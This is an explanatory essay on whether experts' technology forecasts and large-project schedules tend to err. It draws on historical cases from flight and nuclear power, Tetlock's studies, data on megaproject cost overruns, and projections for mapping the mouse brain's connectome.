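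Newcomb also had a stronger, more general argument. He wrote that people almost never solve a problem that defeated their predecessors unless they discover something those predecessors had never conceived of. Mathematicians had tried for thousands of years to construct a square equal in area to a circle, and eventually proved that it was impossible with the methods they had allowed themselves. It was reasonable for Newcomb to use old problems that had defeated everyone as a reference class, but he treated a rule with exceptions as nearly a proof.

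The only source for Wilbur Wright's fifty-year prediction is his own speech seven years later. This weakens what otherwise looks like better evidence that experts are too pessimistic, because he knew more about flying than almost anyone.

### Rutherford and Fermi on nuclear energy

Ernest Rutherford, who discovered the atomic nucleus, said in 1933 that anyone who expected a source of power from transforming atoms was "talking moonshine". Physicists could already break up nuclei by firing particles at them. Most of the particles missed, so the process used far more energy than it released, and Rutherford was right that this method could not produce useful power.

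Rutherford didn't foresee a reaction that keeps itself going. The physicist Leo Szilard, who had read about Rutherford's remark, realised that if one neutron could break up a nucleus and release two more, those two could break up two further nuclei, and so on. He didn't know which element would do this. Other scientists discovered in 1938 that neutrons split uranium, and Enrico Fermi's team in Chicago ran the first nuclear reactor in December 1942, nine years after Rutherford's remark. *Overconfident Pessimism* puts the gap at 18 years, which fits a count to 1951, when a reactor first generated electricity.

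Clarke's theory fits Rutherford better than it fits Newcomb. Rutherford knew the existing methods as well as anybody, but the important fact had not yet been discovered. Clarke thought harnessing atomic energy might have taken "the better part of a century" without the pressure of war. If so, Rutherford's forecast also failed because governments spent so much on the bomb.

In 1939, Fermi told Szilard that a chain reaction was a "remote possibility". When colleagues asked what that meant, he said ten per cent. The physicist Isidor Rabi replied that ten per cent is not remote "if it means that we may die of it".

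| Forecaster | Age | Work on the problem | Verdict | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wilbur Wright, 1901 | 34 | building gliders | no flight for fifty years | flew in 1903 |
| Newcomb, 1901–03 | 66 to 68 | none | not with known materials and forces | Wrights flew 24 miles in 1905 |
| Rutherford, 1933 | 62 | leading nuclear physicist | "moonshine" | first reactor in 1942 |
| Fermi, 1939 | 37 | about to begin experiments | 10% chance of a chain reaction | achieved it in 1942 |

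Two of the four were in their thirties, so age doesn't explain much. Clarke's law covers all four only if "elderly" means over thirty, which is how he jokingly defined it for physics.

### The dispute over these examples

The philosopher Toby Ord, in *The Precipice* (2020), and the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017), both use these cases to argue that a technology can arrive soon after leading scientists have called it impossible or distant. Ord thinks that an eminent scientist's dismissal of a technology is a reason to doubt it, but that such dismissals haven't been reliable enough for us "to bet our lives against it".

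*Failures in technology forecasting*, a reply published on the discussion forum LessWrong, agrees with that conclusion but finds the evidence weaker than it looks. Ord writes that Szilard had his idea the morning after Rutherford's remark, but adds in a footnote that the remark annoyed Szilard into looking for a way, so the timing was less of a coincidence. The footnote also raises the possibility that Rutherford was deliberately hiding a potential weapon. The reply suggests that Wright may have invented or misremembered his prediction, or made it in a moment of frustration. The prediction was also a private remark, so it may be weak evidence about experts' public forecasts.

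One reader replied that the Szilard story supports Ord, because a technology is very hard to predict if dismissing it can bring it about. The reader also objected that the suggestions about Wright were speculation. They were, but that doesn't make a single recollection stronger evidence.

The reply suggests that Fermi may have been well calibrated, meaning that things he gave a 10% chance would happen about a tenth of the time. A reader responded that calibration makes little practical difference if an expert who means 10% says "remote", since listeners will prepare for something much less likely. Another objection was that even at 10% Fermi thought a chain reaction would probably prove impossible, so he must have lacked most of the information he needed. Both objections seem right, but asking experts for numbers would solve only the first problem.

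Yudkowsky also notes that most people learned about atomic bombs from the headlines about Hiroshima. But according to the reply, governments had kept the work secret, and most people working on the Manhattan Project didn't know its purpose. The public's surprise is therefore weak evidence of how accurately informed experts forecast.

The reply's most important objection is to how Ord and Yudkowsky found their examples. Suppose experts have made 1,000 confident dismissals, each with a 1% chance of being wrong. About ten would be wrong, and there is a 99% chance that at least four would be, so someone searching for four embarrassing mistakes would almost certainly find them. The same search would succeed if 99% of the dismissals were wrong, so finding four mistakes barely helps to distinguish excellent experts from terrible ones. If someone picked four dismissals at random and all were wrong,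 that would be very strong evidence that experts err more often, because with a 1% error rate it would happen only once in 100 million tries.

Readers pointed out that if flight and nuclear weapons both belong on a list of the hundred most important technologies, then at least 2% of that list took most of the world by surprise. A 2% chance may matter a great deal if the technology is dangerous. They also pointed out that anyone who looks hard enough can find a reason not to count almost any failed prediction as a serious one. The four cases show that confident dismissals by leading experts sometimes fail within a few years, but they can't establish that experts are usually too pessimistic.

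### Reasons to name a late date

People who believe the same thing about a project can still name different dates, because they lose different amounts when they turn out to be wrong. Suppose that each year a project runs past the date someone named costs that person L, and each year by which the named date was too late costs E. Moving the date back a year saves L if the project would otherwise run over, and costs E if it wouldn't. These balance when the chance of finishing by the named date is

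L / (L + E).

Suppose three people all think a project is equally likely to take any time from 8 to 18 years. The first is hurt equally by each year the project finishes before or after the forecast date, and should forecast 13 years. The second is hurt nine times as much by each year late as by each year early, and should forecast 17 years, which gives a 90% chance of finishing on time. The third wins support by naming an early date and loses little by missing it. If each year early hurts this person nine times as much as each year late, the best forecast is 9 years. All three forecasts are consistent with the same beliefs about the project, but only the first is a central estimate.

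A commenter on *Overconfident Pessimism* thinks scientists risk looking like mere enthusiasts if they promise something that fails to appear, but lose no prestige if they wrongly doubt something. Energy experts' fear of being laughed at for predicting steep price falls fits this claim. The career of the British astronomer Richard Woolley fits it too. He called space travel "utter bilge" in 1956, the year before the first satellite. Newspapers reminded him of it, but he still became a leading member of the committee that advised the British government on space research. On the other hand, people have mocked Simon Newcomb for more than a century for his doubts about flying machines. The incentive is plausible but unmeasured. Measuring it would require following the careers of scientists who made each kind of mistake.

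**Competition for funds.** Scientists may also talk down a project that would take money from their own work. Time reported in 1956 that Woolley also said nobody would pay for space travel, and that people would learn more if astronomers spent the same money on equipment. His statement was partly a forecast and partly an argument for funding astronomy instead. Opponents of the genome project who feared losing grants mostly argued about its cost and value, rather than predicting a later completion date.

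Commercial rivals have similar motives. Thomas Edison campaigned against alternating current while he was selling a competing system, and even electrocuted animals to show that it was dangerous. Clarke thought this was probably "dictated by economics rather than genuine conviction". Edison's own work had been dismissed earlier. When he announced in 1878 that he was working on an electric lamp, gas shares fell, and expert witnesses told a British parliamentary committee that his ideas were unworthy of practical men. The gas companies were relieved, but that doesn't show that the witnesses were trying to help them. It is easy to find a motive in cases like these, but much harder to tell whether someone was giving an honest opinion. This effect on forecasts hasn't been measured either.

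A manager who will be punished for finishing late has a reason to add spare time to the schedule, as NASA's James Webb did with the public deadline for the Moon landing. An official schedule that proves too pessimistic may therefore reflect a safety margin rather than what its planners believed.

Nobody knows how common such margins are, and finishing dates may not reveal them. The historian C. Northcote Parkinson observed in 1955 that work expands to fill the time available, so a team with a padded schedule may use up the spare time and finish on the planned date. Padding is a poor explanation for the genome project's early finish, since its leaders set an earlier deadline in 1998.

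### Reasons to name an early date or a low cost

Advocates who need approval for a project have an incentive to understate its cost and duration, because a project that looks quick and cheap is easier to approve. By the time it runs over, stopping may look wasteful. Large projects often cost more than their planners said, but an overrun doesn't show that the planners were deliberately misleading, since they could have sincerely believed the same low estimate.

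Clarke admitted that he, "like all other propagandists for space flight", had overestimated how long it would take and underestimated the cost. He wrote that the enthusiasts of the 1930s would have been "completely discouraged" if they had known it would take billions of dollars. Their low cost estimates seem to reflect hopeful ignorance more than strategy, and that ignorance was useful because it kept them working.

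His dates were also too late. In a novel he wrote in 1947, Clarke put people in orbit in 1970 and on the Moon in 1978, and both happened nine years earlier. Sinsheimer's colleagues also estimated both time and cost for the genome, and they got the duration about right but the cost far too low. Two cases are weak evidence, but both suggest that an advocate's cost estimate may be less reliable than the date.

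Clarke's dates were wrong in both directions. He was too pessimistic about the Moon, but in an article for a Caltech magazine around 1970 he wrote that ultra-intelligent machines would "probably happen by the year 2001", which was too optimistic. He was about equally enthusiastic about both.

### Experts, generalists and simple models

The psychologist Philip Tetlock avoided the problem of selected anecdotes by collecting forecasts before anyone knew the answers. For *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), he gathered tens of thousands of forecasts from 284 people who advised or commented on politics and economics for a living. They estimated the probability of each possible outcome, such as a country's economic growth speeding up, slowing down or staying about the same.

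Specialists forecasting in their own subject were hardly more accurate than experts from other subjects who followed the news. Simple rules, such as assuming that a recent trend would continue, did better than both groups. Students who had read only a short briefing did worse than either group of experts. A moderate amount of knowledge seems to have helped, but more specialised knowledge added little.

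How people reasoned made more difference. Tetlock borrowed the terms "hedgehogs" and "foxes" to distinguish experts who explained events with one big idea from those who combined many smaller ones. Foxes were more accurate, and hedgehogs did particularly badly on long-range forecasts within their own speciality, perhaps because they knew enough to build a persuasive case for whatever they already believed. This is the best support for Clarke's remark about the burden of knowledge, although it concerns overconfidence in general and doesn't show that experts are too pessimistic. Tetlock also found that the experts whom journalists consulted most tended to be less accurate, so confident forecasters may gain attention whether they are too optimistic or too pessimistic.

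Tetlock's later work tested whether some people forecast consistently well. From 2011 to 2015, IARPA, a research agency that serves American intelligence, ran a tournament in which thousands of volunteers forecast world events. Tetlock and his colleagues selected the most accurate 2% each year and called them superforecasters. Most were not specialists in the subjects they forecast, yet they generally stayed accurate in later years. They usually started with how often similar events had happened, then looked at the details of the case, and they updated their forecasts often.

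Researchers have found a similar advantage for simple methods in medicine and psychology. Grove and colleagues (2000) reviewed 136 studies that compared professionals' judgements with statistical formulas on tasks such as diagnosing patients and predicting their behaviour. The formulas were clearly better in nearly half of the studies and about equal in most of the rest. The professionals were clearly better in only eight.

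These results apply only partly to a goal such as sequencing a genome or harnessing nuclear energy. Most of the tournament's questions had answers within a year, and Tetlock found that experts' accuracy on political questions fell towards chance about five years ahead. A formula also needs past cases or a trend. A forecaster in 1986 could have extrapolated from the growth in DNA sequencing, but a forecaster in 1933 had no such trend for nuclear power because nobody had yet produced any useful amount of it.

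## How often large projects and technology forecasts miss, and in which direction

Newcomb, Rutherford and the other famous sceptics are remembered because they were wrong, so their cases can't show how often experts are wrong. Measuring that requires forecasts collected without regard to how they turned out. Researchers have come closest with the official schedules and budgets of large projects, and with lists of technologies that forecasters expected by a certain year. In these collections, forecasters mostly expected too much too soon, but some of that result comes from how researchers chose and scored the forecasts.

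### Large construction projects

Bent Flyvbjerg, who studies project management at Oxford and Copenhagen, has built a database of more than 16,000 large projects, including roads, dams, computer systems and Olympic Games. In an interview with Mind Tools (2023), his co-author Dan Gardner said that just under half of the projects kept to their budget, 8.5% kept to both budget and schedule, and 0.5% also delivered the benefits that their planners had promised. So more than four in five of the projects that kept to their budget finished late. These figures group projects that finished early with those that finished exactly on time, so we can't tell from them how often a schedule was too pessimistic.

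*The Cost-Benefit Fallacy* (Flyvbjerg and Bester, 2021) covers 2,062 public investments in 104 countries, dating from 1927 to 2013. It compares each project's final cost, adjusted for inflation, with the estimate at the time of the decision to build, and its benefits, such as first-year rail passenger numbers, with the forecast.

| Type | Projects with cost data | Average cost overrun | Average benefits, as a share of the forecast |
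|---|---|---|---|
| Dams | 243 | 96% | 89% |
| Bus rapid transit | 6 | 41% | 42% |
| Rail | 264 | 40% | 66% |
| Tunnels | 48 | 36% | 81% |
| Power plants | 100 | 36% | 94% |
| Buildings | 24 | 36% | 99% |
| Bridges | 49 | 32% | 96% |
| Roads | 869 | 24% | 96% |

All eight types cost more than planned on average. The paper's text puts the overrun for dams at 85%, but its size is unclear. Overruns vary even more among other kinds of project. The Olympic Games of 1960 to 2016 overran by 156% on average, according to REF 2021, an assessment of research at British universities. Flyvbjerg's average overruns for power generation range from 1% for solar to 117% for nuclear. Ansar and Flyvbjerg argue in *How to Solve Big Problems* (2022) that projects do better when builders can repeat a small unit many times and learn from each one, as they can with solar panels.

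A few extreme cost overruns can account for most of the average overrun. *What You Should Know About Megaprojects, and Why* (Flyvbjerg, 2014) reports overruns of 300% for the Furka base tunnel in Switzerland and 220% for Boston's Big Dig road tunnel. In one set of Flyvbjerg's figures for computing projects, the average overrun was 107%. About a fifth of the projects overran by at least 50%, and their average overrun was 519%. That fifth accounts for nearly all of the 107%, so the other four-fifths must have come in close to budget on average.

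### How projects get into the data

For an earlier study, *Underestimating Costs in Public Works Projects*, Flyvbjerg, Skamris Holm and Buhl (2002) spent four years looking for transport projects with usable cost records, so their sample was not random. They found 343 projects and rejected 85 because the data were too poor. Nine in ten of the remaining 258 had gone over budget, and *Survival of the Unfittest* adds that cost estimates had not improved in 70 years.

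The 2,062 investments also include only projects whose records somebody kept and released. Flyvbjerg and Bester think the true overruns are probably larger, since badly run projects often don't publish their figures. That is plausible, but spectacular failures also attract auditors and journalists, who leave their own records.

They also warn that governments build only the projects with favorable estimates. Suppose that many towns each plan a bridge that will really cost $100 million. Their engineers make honest estimates, which come out at $80 million, $100 million or $120 million equally often. If towns build only the bridges with estimates of $100 million or less, half of the finished bridges will overrun by 25% and half won't overrun at all. The average overrun is 12.5%, even though the engineers weren't biased. The same happens with completion dates when sponsors choose the team that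 promises to finish first.

Databases of finished projects tend to omit very pessimistic forecasts, because a project that planners expect to take sixty years probably won't get funded. Baltimore's estimate of a hundred years could have appeared in one only if someone had adopted it as a schedule.

Critics also object that outsiders can't check Flyvbjerg's data. *Project delivery performance* (Chapman, 2024) raises this objection and instead studies all 138 major road schemes that England's national roads company and its predecessors completed from 2001 to 2016. The records are public, and nobody had to choose a sample. The median scheme cost 2.4% more than its estimate, and 42% of schemes came in on or under budget. Savings on some schemes more than paid for overruns on others. In the second half of the period, the typical scheme cost 6% less than planned.

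Other researchers have found small overruns too. *Cost overruns in Large-Scale Transportation Infrastructure Projects* (2013) cites a study of Norwegian roads with an average overrun of 7.9%, and a Dutch study in which overruns were common but did not exceed 20%. England's road builder is closely supervised and may not be typical. Even so, these results suggest that large overruns are not inevitable, and the improvement in England shows that estimates can get better.

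Researchers also disagree about the causes. Flyvbjerg blames optimism and deliberate understatement. Peter Love of Curtin University puts more weight on changes to the project itself, according to *Why are Megaprojects, Including Nuclear Power Plants, Delivered Overbudget and Late?* (2018). For example, if a town estimates the cost of a two-lane bridge and then builds four lanes, the final cost is a poor measure of how accurate the estimate was.

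### Plans for one's own work

Experiments on the planning fallacy can separate honest optimism from some of these other explanations. Kahneman and Tversky thought that planners go wrong because they picture their own project step by step. Kahneman's favourite example was a team he assembled in Israel to write a school textbook on decision making. Its members estimated they would need 18 to 30 months. One member, a curriculum expert, then recalled that about 40% of comparable teams had never finished and that the rest had taken seven to ten years. He had known this when he made his own estimate, which was similar to everyone else's. The team carried on anyway and took eight years.

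Buehler and colleagues found the same habit in their experiments. When people predicted how long a task would take, they thought mainly about their plans and explained away earlier delays as irrelevant to the new task. About 30% of the thesis students finished by the date they had predicted. Just under half finished by the date they had given assuming everything would go as badly as possible.

In a follow-up published in 1995, the researchers asked students for the dates by which they were 50%, 75% and 99% sure they would finish an academic project. Only 13%, 19% and 45% finished by those dates, respectively. *Backward planning* cites many later experiments with similar results for personal, academic and work-related tasks.

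The students had no funding to win by naming an early date, and nobody had selected them for promising to finish soon. These two explanations for construction overruns therefore can't account for the students' errors, which must come at least partly from sincere optimism. However, the experiments provide little evidence about outsiders who judge whether a goal is possible at all.

### Large scientific projects

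Ansar and Flyvbjerg used budgets, government audits and launch records to study costs and schedules for NASA missions from 1963 to 2019. Nine in ten of the 122 missions with schedule data were late. The median schedule overrun was 35% and the average was 57%. Costs overran by 90% on average.

SpaceX, the private rocket company, was no better than NASA at keeping to schedule. All 15 of its missions with data were late, by 40% on average, and the difference from NASA was not statistically significant. But SpaceX took about four years on average from the decision to build to completion, while NASA took about seven. Ansar and Flyvbjerg think that Elon Musk, its founder, sets early dates to motivate his staff and attract customers and investors.

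NASA estimated in 2010 that it would have spent $1.7 billion to $4 billion developing SpaceX's Falcon 9 rocket. SpaceX had spent about $390 million, including its work on a smaller rocket. A cost forecast based on NASA's usual spending would have been far too high, even though SpaceX's own schedules were too optimistic. A project can therefore fall behind its official schedule and still surprise outsiders with its progress.

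The James Webb Space Telescope shows how much an overrun depends on the starting estimate. *Why do large projects go over budget?*, from strategy+business, says the telescope went 450% over budget. When NASA formally committed to it in 2009, the agency promised a launch in June 2014 and a total cost of about $5 billion. The telescope launched in December 2021, seven and a half years late, and cost about $9.7 billion, an overrun of about 95% from that commitment. The 450% figure implies a starting estimate of less than $2 billion, which must date from several years earlier, when much less of the design existed.

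The schedule for ITER, an international fusion reactor under construction in France, has been slipping for longer. When its members signed the founding agreement in 2006, they planned to start the machine in 2016. The table gives the schedules since then. Deuterium and tritium are the forms of hydrogen that ITER will fuse to produce large amounts of energy.

| Schedule set in | Start of operation | Start of deuterium–tritium fusion |
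|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 2019 | 2027 |
| 2016 | 2025 | 2035 |
| 2024 | 2034 | 2039 |

At each of these revisions, the start of operation was still nine or ten years away. The planned 2034 start differs somewhat from the earlier milestones, though. The 2016 schedule called for a brief first test of an incomplete machine in 2025, whereas the 2024 schedule calls for a more complete machine that can begin research straight away. This is partly why the start moved by nine years but deuterium–tritium fusion by only four.

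The Superconducting Super Collider, a particle accelerator in Texas with a planned 87-kilometre ring, was never finished. Its estimated cost rose from $4.4 billion in 1987 to about $11 billion in 1993, when Congress cancelled it after spending about $2 billion. Its planners were clearly too optimistic, but its delay can't be calculated because it has no completion date. Studies that average delays only in finished projects therefore miss some of the worst optimistic errors.

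Official audits suggest that agencies can get better at managing science projects. In 1990 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for the US Congress, put NASA's and the Energy Department's management of large contracts on its list of high-risk programmes. NASA was still on the list in its February 2025 update. But the auditors removed the Energy Department's Office of Science, which builds accelerators and other research machines, in 2009 because it had become better at managing its projects. The genome project's early finish was unusual, but the Energy Department, which took part in it, has since kept other scientific projects under control.

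### Technology forecasts for a distant year

Technology forecasts are more like the early judgments about flight and the genome than project schedules are, because they usually aren't anyone's official plan. Few researchers have checked large sets of these forecasts against what happened, and their results differ widely.

In 1967 the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener listed 100 innovations they thought very likely by 2000. Richard Albright checked the list in 2002 and reported that about 80% of the forecasts on computers and communications were correct, compared with fewer than half in all other fields. He thought the difference arose because computing by 1967 already had a steady record of improvement that forecasters could extend.

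In a stricter test published in 2013, Fye and colleagues took forecasts that gave a year for an event and counted each as a success if that year was off by no more than 30% of the forecast's time horizon. A forecast made in 2000 for 2010 had to come true between 2007 and 2013. Forecasts up to ten years ahead succeeded 38% to 39% of the time, and longer ones only 14% of the time, even though they had a wider window. *Modeling Progress in AI* (Brundage, 2015) says that an earlier report from the same research programme, by Carie Mullins, found short-term forecasts more accurate than long-term ones and numerical forecasts more accurate than verbal ones.

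*Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (Kott and Perconti, 2018) reported a much more favourable result. Kott and Perconti took 81 predictions about land warfare in 2020 from works published in the 1990s, including a think-tank report, a magazine article and a novel. Ten senior US Army scientists scored each prediction they felt qualified to judge, from 0 (false) to 1 (entirely true). The average score was 0.76. Predictions about sensing, computing and communications averaged 0.87, while those about weapons, vehicles and armour averaged 0.65, which is much the same pattern as Albright had found.

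The two studies' results differ so much mainly because they tested different things. Fye and colleagues asked whether an event happened near the predicted year. Kott and Perconti asked whether the technology existed anywhere in the world by 2020, even in experimental use. Suppose someone predicts in 2000 that a new sensor will exist in 2020, and engineers build it in 2008. The forecast fails under Fye's rule, which requires the sensor to appear between 2014 and 2026, but succeeds under Kott and Perconti's, even though it was twelve years too pessimistic.

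Kott and Perconti's method can hardly detect pessimism. If a prediction that something will exist by 2020 is wrong, the forecaster was too optimistic. Only a prediction that something will not exist can be too pessimistic, and the list contains few of those. They also didn't count the technologies that appeared by 2020 without anyone predicting them. They call this a profound limitation and think such a miss is as serious as a false prediction.

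The high score also depends on how hard the predictions were. One of the 81 was that a mortar round would be precision guided, and Sweden had put such a round into service in 1994. Two sources predicted that an aircraft would carry a laser able to destroy other aircraft, while a third predicted that no laser weapons would be available on the ground or in the air, so the scientists could not mark both predictions as true.

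A smaller study was better designed to detect errors in both directions, because half of its forecasts predicted that something would happen and half that it would not. In 1981, researchers collected 18 forecasts about mental health care over the following thirty years, and 13 proved right. Coin tosses would do at least that well about 5% of the time, so the forecasters probably knew something, but five errors are too few to establish a bias in either direction.

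Luke Muehlhauser, who wrote Open Philanthropy's review of long-range forecasting, commissioned another study from the team behind Fye's paper. The study, which Mullins published in 2018, covered more than 400 forecasts with horizons of at least ten years. Muehlhauser advised against drawing major conclusions from it because it treated every forecast as a prediction of when something would first happen.

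That rule produced some strange scores. In 1975, forecasters said that NASA's deep-space stations would have a particular set of antennas in 1985. They did, but they already had them in 1972, so the study recorded an error of 13 years. This looks like a very pessimistic forecast, but the forecasters had simply expected no change. In 1978, others predicted that 55.2% of Canadian women of working age would have jobs in 1990. The true figure was fairly close, at 58.5%, but the study marked the forecast as wrong because employment had reached 55% in 1985, slightly too early. Predictions that something would not happen don't fit the rule at all, such as the correct prediction that fusion would not be a significant source of energy in 2000.

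Muehlhauser also found that even a clear forecast may be hard to check if governments stop publishing the relevant figures. He knew of no famous long-range study whose authors or funders had later checked its predictions, which suggests that the forecasters had little incentive to be accurate.

He also re-examined Tetlock's finding that experts' accuracy on political questions fell towards chance about five years ahead. The fall was smaller than he had expected. By Tetlock's scores, experts' forecasts explained about 16% of the variation in outcomes one or two years ahead, and about 13% over longer periods, mostly three to five years. Both figures are low, but expert forecasts don't become useless after five years.

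### Ten surprises in a hundred

Suppose experts give each of 100 separate goals a 10% chance of success within thirty years, and these odds are exactly right. On average, people will reach ten of the goals. The number will usually fall between about 4 and 16, and the chance that nobody reaches any of them is less than 1 in 30,000.

Suppose experts give each of 100 goals a 10% chance of being achieved within thirty years, and ten of them are. The forecasts were accurate, and giving the goals a higher chance would have made them worse. But a writer can now tell ten true stories about people achieving a goal that experts had called unlikely, and each story seems to show that the experts were too pessimistic. Hardly anyone writes about the 90 goals that nobody achieved, which are the evidence that the experts were right.

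A list of broken promises can also mislead. If experts correctly give each of another 100 goals a 90% chance, about ten will fail. A sceptical writer can quote those ten, perhaps add a real example such as the Human Brain Project, and conclude that experts always promise too much.

| Chance that experts gave | Goals | Reached | Not reached | Stories for a writer to collect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
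| 10% | 100 | 10 | 90 | 10 successes that experts doubted |
| 90% | 100 | 90 | 10 | 10 failures that experts had backed |

Both writers take their examples from the same perfectly calibrated experts. Each started with an outcome and looked back for a forecast it contradicted. If they had started with the forecasts, they would have found that the 10% forecasts came true 10% of the time and the 90% forecasts came true 90% of the time.

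A long list of surprises proves that experts can't treat a 10% chance as zero, and that anyone who said "never" about many of those goals was overconfident.

### What would show a general bias

To test for a general bias, researchers would need every forecast that a defined group of experts made in a certain period, or a random sample of them, recorded before anyone knew the outcomes. These would have to include predictions that a goal was impossible or far off as well as predictions of success, and forecasts about goals that people later abandoned. Researchers would also need clear criteria for judging whether each forecast came true. They should analyse official schedules separately from judgments of feasibility, since pooling them could hide opposite biases.

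The sample would have to be fairly large. If experts give each of n independent goals a probability p and are right, the share that succeeds will typically differ from p by about

√(p(1 − p)/n).

If experts give each of 100 goals a 10% chance of success, the standard error of the success rate is 3 percentage points. If the true rate is 20%, twice what the experts said, researchers would need about 85 forecasts to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference by the usual statistical standard. If the true rate is 15%, they would need about 300. The forecasts must also be about separate events, unlike those for the three COVID-19 vaccine milestones.

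To test forecasts that name a date, researchers could ask experts for the date by which they think success is as likely as not, wait until all those dates have passed, and count how many goals people had reached in time. If the forecasts were unbiased, the share should be about half. A much higher share would mean the experts were too pessimistic, and a much lower one that they were too optimistic.

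Scoring a long-range forecast can take a very long time. An expert who in 1985 gave even odds of sequencing the human genome by 2085 could not be scored fairly until 2085. But researchers could also have asked for the date by which the expert saw a 10% chance of success. If the answer had been 2010, they could have checked it in 2010, along with similar forecasts for other goals. If three in ten of those goals had been reached by their 10% dates, researchers would have had real evidence of pessimism without waiting for the rest.

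None of the collections above meets all these conditions. Tetlock's may come closest, because he recorded probabilities in advance and some of his questions were about events up to 25 years ahead. Several were about whether particular countries would acquire nuclear weapons, which is partly a difficult technical goal. In 2023 he and his colleagues reported that specialists had beaten generalists at forecasting nuclear proliferation, but not at forecasting changes to national borders. Nobody has kept a comparable record of what biologists, physicists and engineers think can't be achieved.

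## Forecasts about mapping, simulating and understanding the brain

Neuroscientists haven't kept a full record of what they think is impossible either, but they have made some unusually specific forecasts. Both optimists and sceptics cite the genome project when arguing about these forecasts, and the comparison fits some goals better than others.

Making a connectome, a map of neurons and their connections, is the goal most like sequencing a genome, because researchers know how much tissue there is and what they have to do with it. Emulating a brain means running a copy of it on a computer, which also requires knowing how each neuron responds to the signals it receives. Understanding a brain means explaining how the activity of its neurons produces perception, memory or a decision. Reaching one goal doesn't guarantee the others. Biologists have had a map of a worm's wiring for forty years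 and still can't emulate its nervous system, and a team might one day emulate a human brain without being able to explain how it works.

### Crick's cubic millimetre

In 1979 Francis Crick, who shared a Nobel Prize for discovering the structure of DNA, wrote in Scientific American that it was "no use asking for the impossible". His example, quoted in Kim's *Attempting the impossible*, was an exact wiring diagram of one cubic millimetre of brain, along with a record of every neuron's firing.

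In April 2025 the American research programme MICrONS published a map of a cubic millimetre of a mouse's visual cortex, which processes what the animal sees. More than 150 scientists had worked on it for over seven years, according to NIH's *Scientists map unprecedented detail of connections and visual perception*. They first recorded activity in the tissue while the mouse watched video clips. Then they cut the same tissue into very thin slices, photographed the slices with electron microscopes, and used software to trace each neuron from one image to the next. The map contains more than half a billion connections, according to Princeton University (2025).

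Zimmer (2025) wrote in the New York Times that the team had achieved what Crick thought would forever exceed our understanding. But Crick didn't say "forever", and he was wrong only if he meant that nobody would ever do it. He gave no date, so we can't calculate an error in years. He was discussing which methods biologists should develop, and went on to ask for more modest ones, such as a way to stain every neuron connected to a single chosen cell. That was sound advice in 1979, when biologists were still tracing the 302 neurons of a worm by hand.

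The Science Museum's *The most complete map of a brain is unveiled today* says the team has "come close" to the feat Crick called impossible. That seems right, since the wiring diagram is not yet exact and the record of firing is incomplete. The software found about 120,000 neurons, but E11 Bio (2025), a non-profit that develops mapping methods, notes that researchers had comprehensively traced only about 1,500 of them. The recordings covered about 75,000 neurons and tracked calcium levels, which change too slowly to show each time a neuron fires.

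### Mapping a whole mouse brain

| Map | Published | Neurons | Time taken | Cost per neuron |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roundworm (*C. elegans*) | 1986 | 302 | over 10 years | about $16,500 |
| Fruit fly brain | 2024 | about 140,000 | over 10 years | about $100 |
| Cubic millimetre of mouse cortex | 2025 | about 120,000, mostly not checked | over 7 years | about $1,000 for proofreading alone |
| Whole mouse brain | not done | about 70 million | | |

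The times for the worm and the fly come from Asimov Press' *Barcoding Brains*. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025) estimated the inflation-adjusted cost for the worm in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, and Schons gives the other costs.

Between the worm and the fly, the cost per neuron halved about every five years, whereas the cost of DNA sequencing halved every ten months. *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025) projects about $1 per neuron by 2030. At the old pace the cost would still be around $50, so the projection relies on new methods.

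The trend is also hard to use because neurons differ so much. Proofreading a fruit fly neuron takes 20 to 30 minutes, while a mouse neuron, which is larger and has many more branches, can take 40 hours or more. Measures of how far researchers still have to go also differ. The mouse brain has about 500 times as many neurons as the fly's, but Payne (2024), in *A roadmap to scale connectomics to entire mammalian brains*, calls it about 6,500 times larger, and *Comparative prospects of imaging methods for whole-brain mammalian connectomics* (2024) puts it at 28,571 times larger by volume.

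The Wellcome Trust's 2023 report estimated what a whole mouse brain would require with the methods of the time:

| Task | Cost | Time or scale |
|---|---|---|
| Imaging | $200–300 million | 20 electron microscopes for five years |
| Aligning the images and tracing neurons by software | about $800 million | two years |
| Proofreading | $7–21 billion | 7 to 15 years, about 100,000 person-years |

Proofreading accounts for most of the cost. The software sometimes splits one neuron into pieces or joins two into one, and a person has to find and fix each mistake. Tracing the 1,500 neurons in the MICrONS map took more than a million manual corrections, and E11 Bio says this implies tens of billions of dollars for a whole brain. At $1,000 a neuron, proofreading 70 million neurons would cost $70 billion.

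These are straight-line estimates, like Gilbert's 30,000 person-years for the genome, and Wellcome treated them that way. Its *Scaling up connectomics* recommends a whole mouse connectome as a goal for the next 10 to 15 years, and says the labor needed for proofreading must fall well below the 100,000 person-years it might take today.

Researchers have since developed several ways to reduce the work. Google's PATHFINDER software has learned from thousands of checked neurons what a real neuron looks like, so it can reject implausible joins automatically. Schons says that it cuts human proofreading about eightyfold. If that held for a whole brain, Wellcome's 100,000 person-years would fall to 1,250, and the cost would fall from $7–21 billion to $90–260 million. However, Zanichelli and colleagues say only that the latest software makes it affordable to map cubic millimetres of mammalian brain,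 and a mouse brain is about 500 cubic millimetres.

E11 Bio makes neurons easier to tell apart. Its researchers get each cell to produce a random combination of proteins, which shows up under a microscope as a coloured barcode. Eighteen proteins, each either present or absent, give 2¹⁸, or 262,144, possible combinations. If all were equally likely, two neighbouring neurons would have a 1 in 262,144 chance of sharing a barcode. Software could then match pieces of the same neuron by colour, even across a gap in the images.

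The barcodes work with expansion microscopy, in which researchers soak tissue in a polymer that swells. Light microscopes can't normally show details smaller than about 200 nanometres, but if the tissue is expanded to 20 times its original width, they can show details that were originally 10 nanometres across. In practice they have reached about 20 nanometres, which is enough to trace neurons in mouse cortex. Light microscopes also cost much less than electron microscopes.

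Storage is a smaller problem. The MICrONS images take up 1.6 petabytes, so images of a whole mouse brain at the same resolution would take up about 800 petabytes. Payne estimates that storing the raw images in the cloud would cost over $1 billion. But Zanichelli and colleagues report methods that compress such images up to 128 times, which could reduce the total to about six petabytes.

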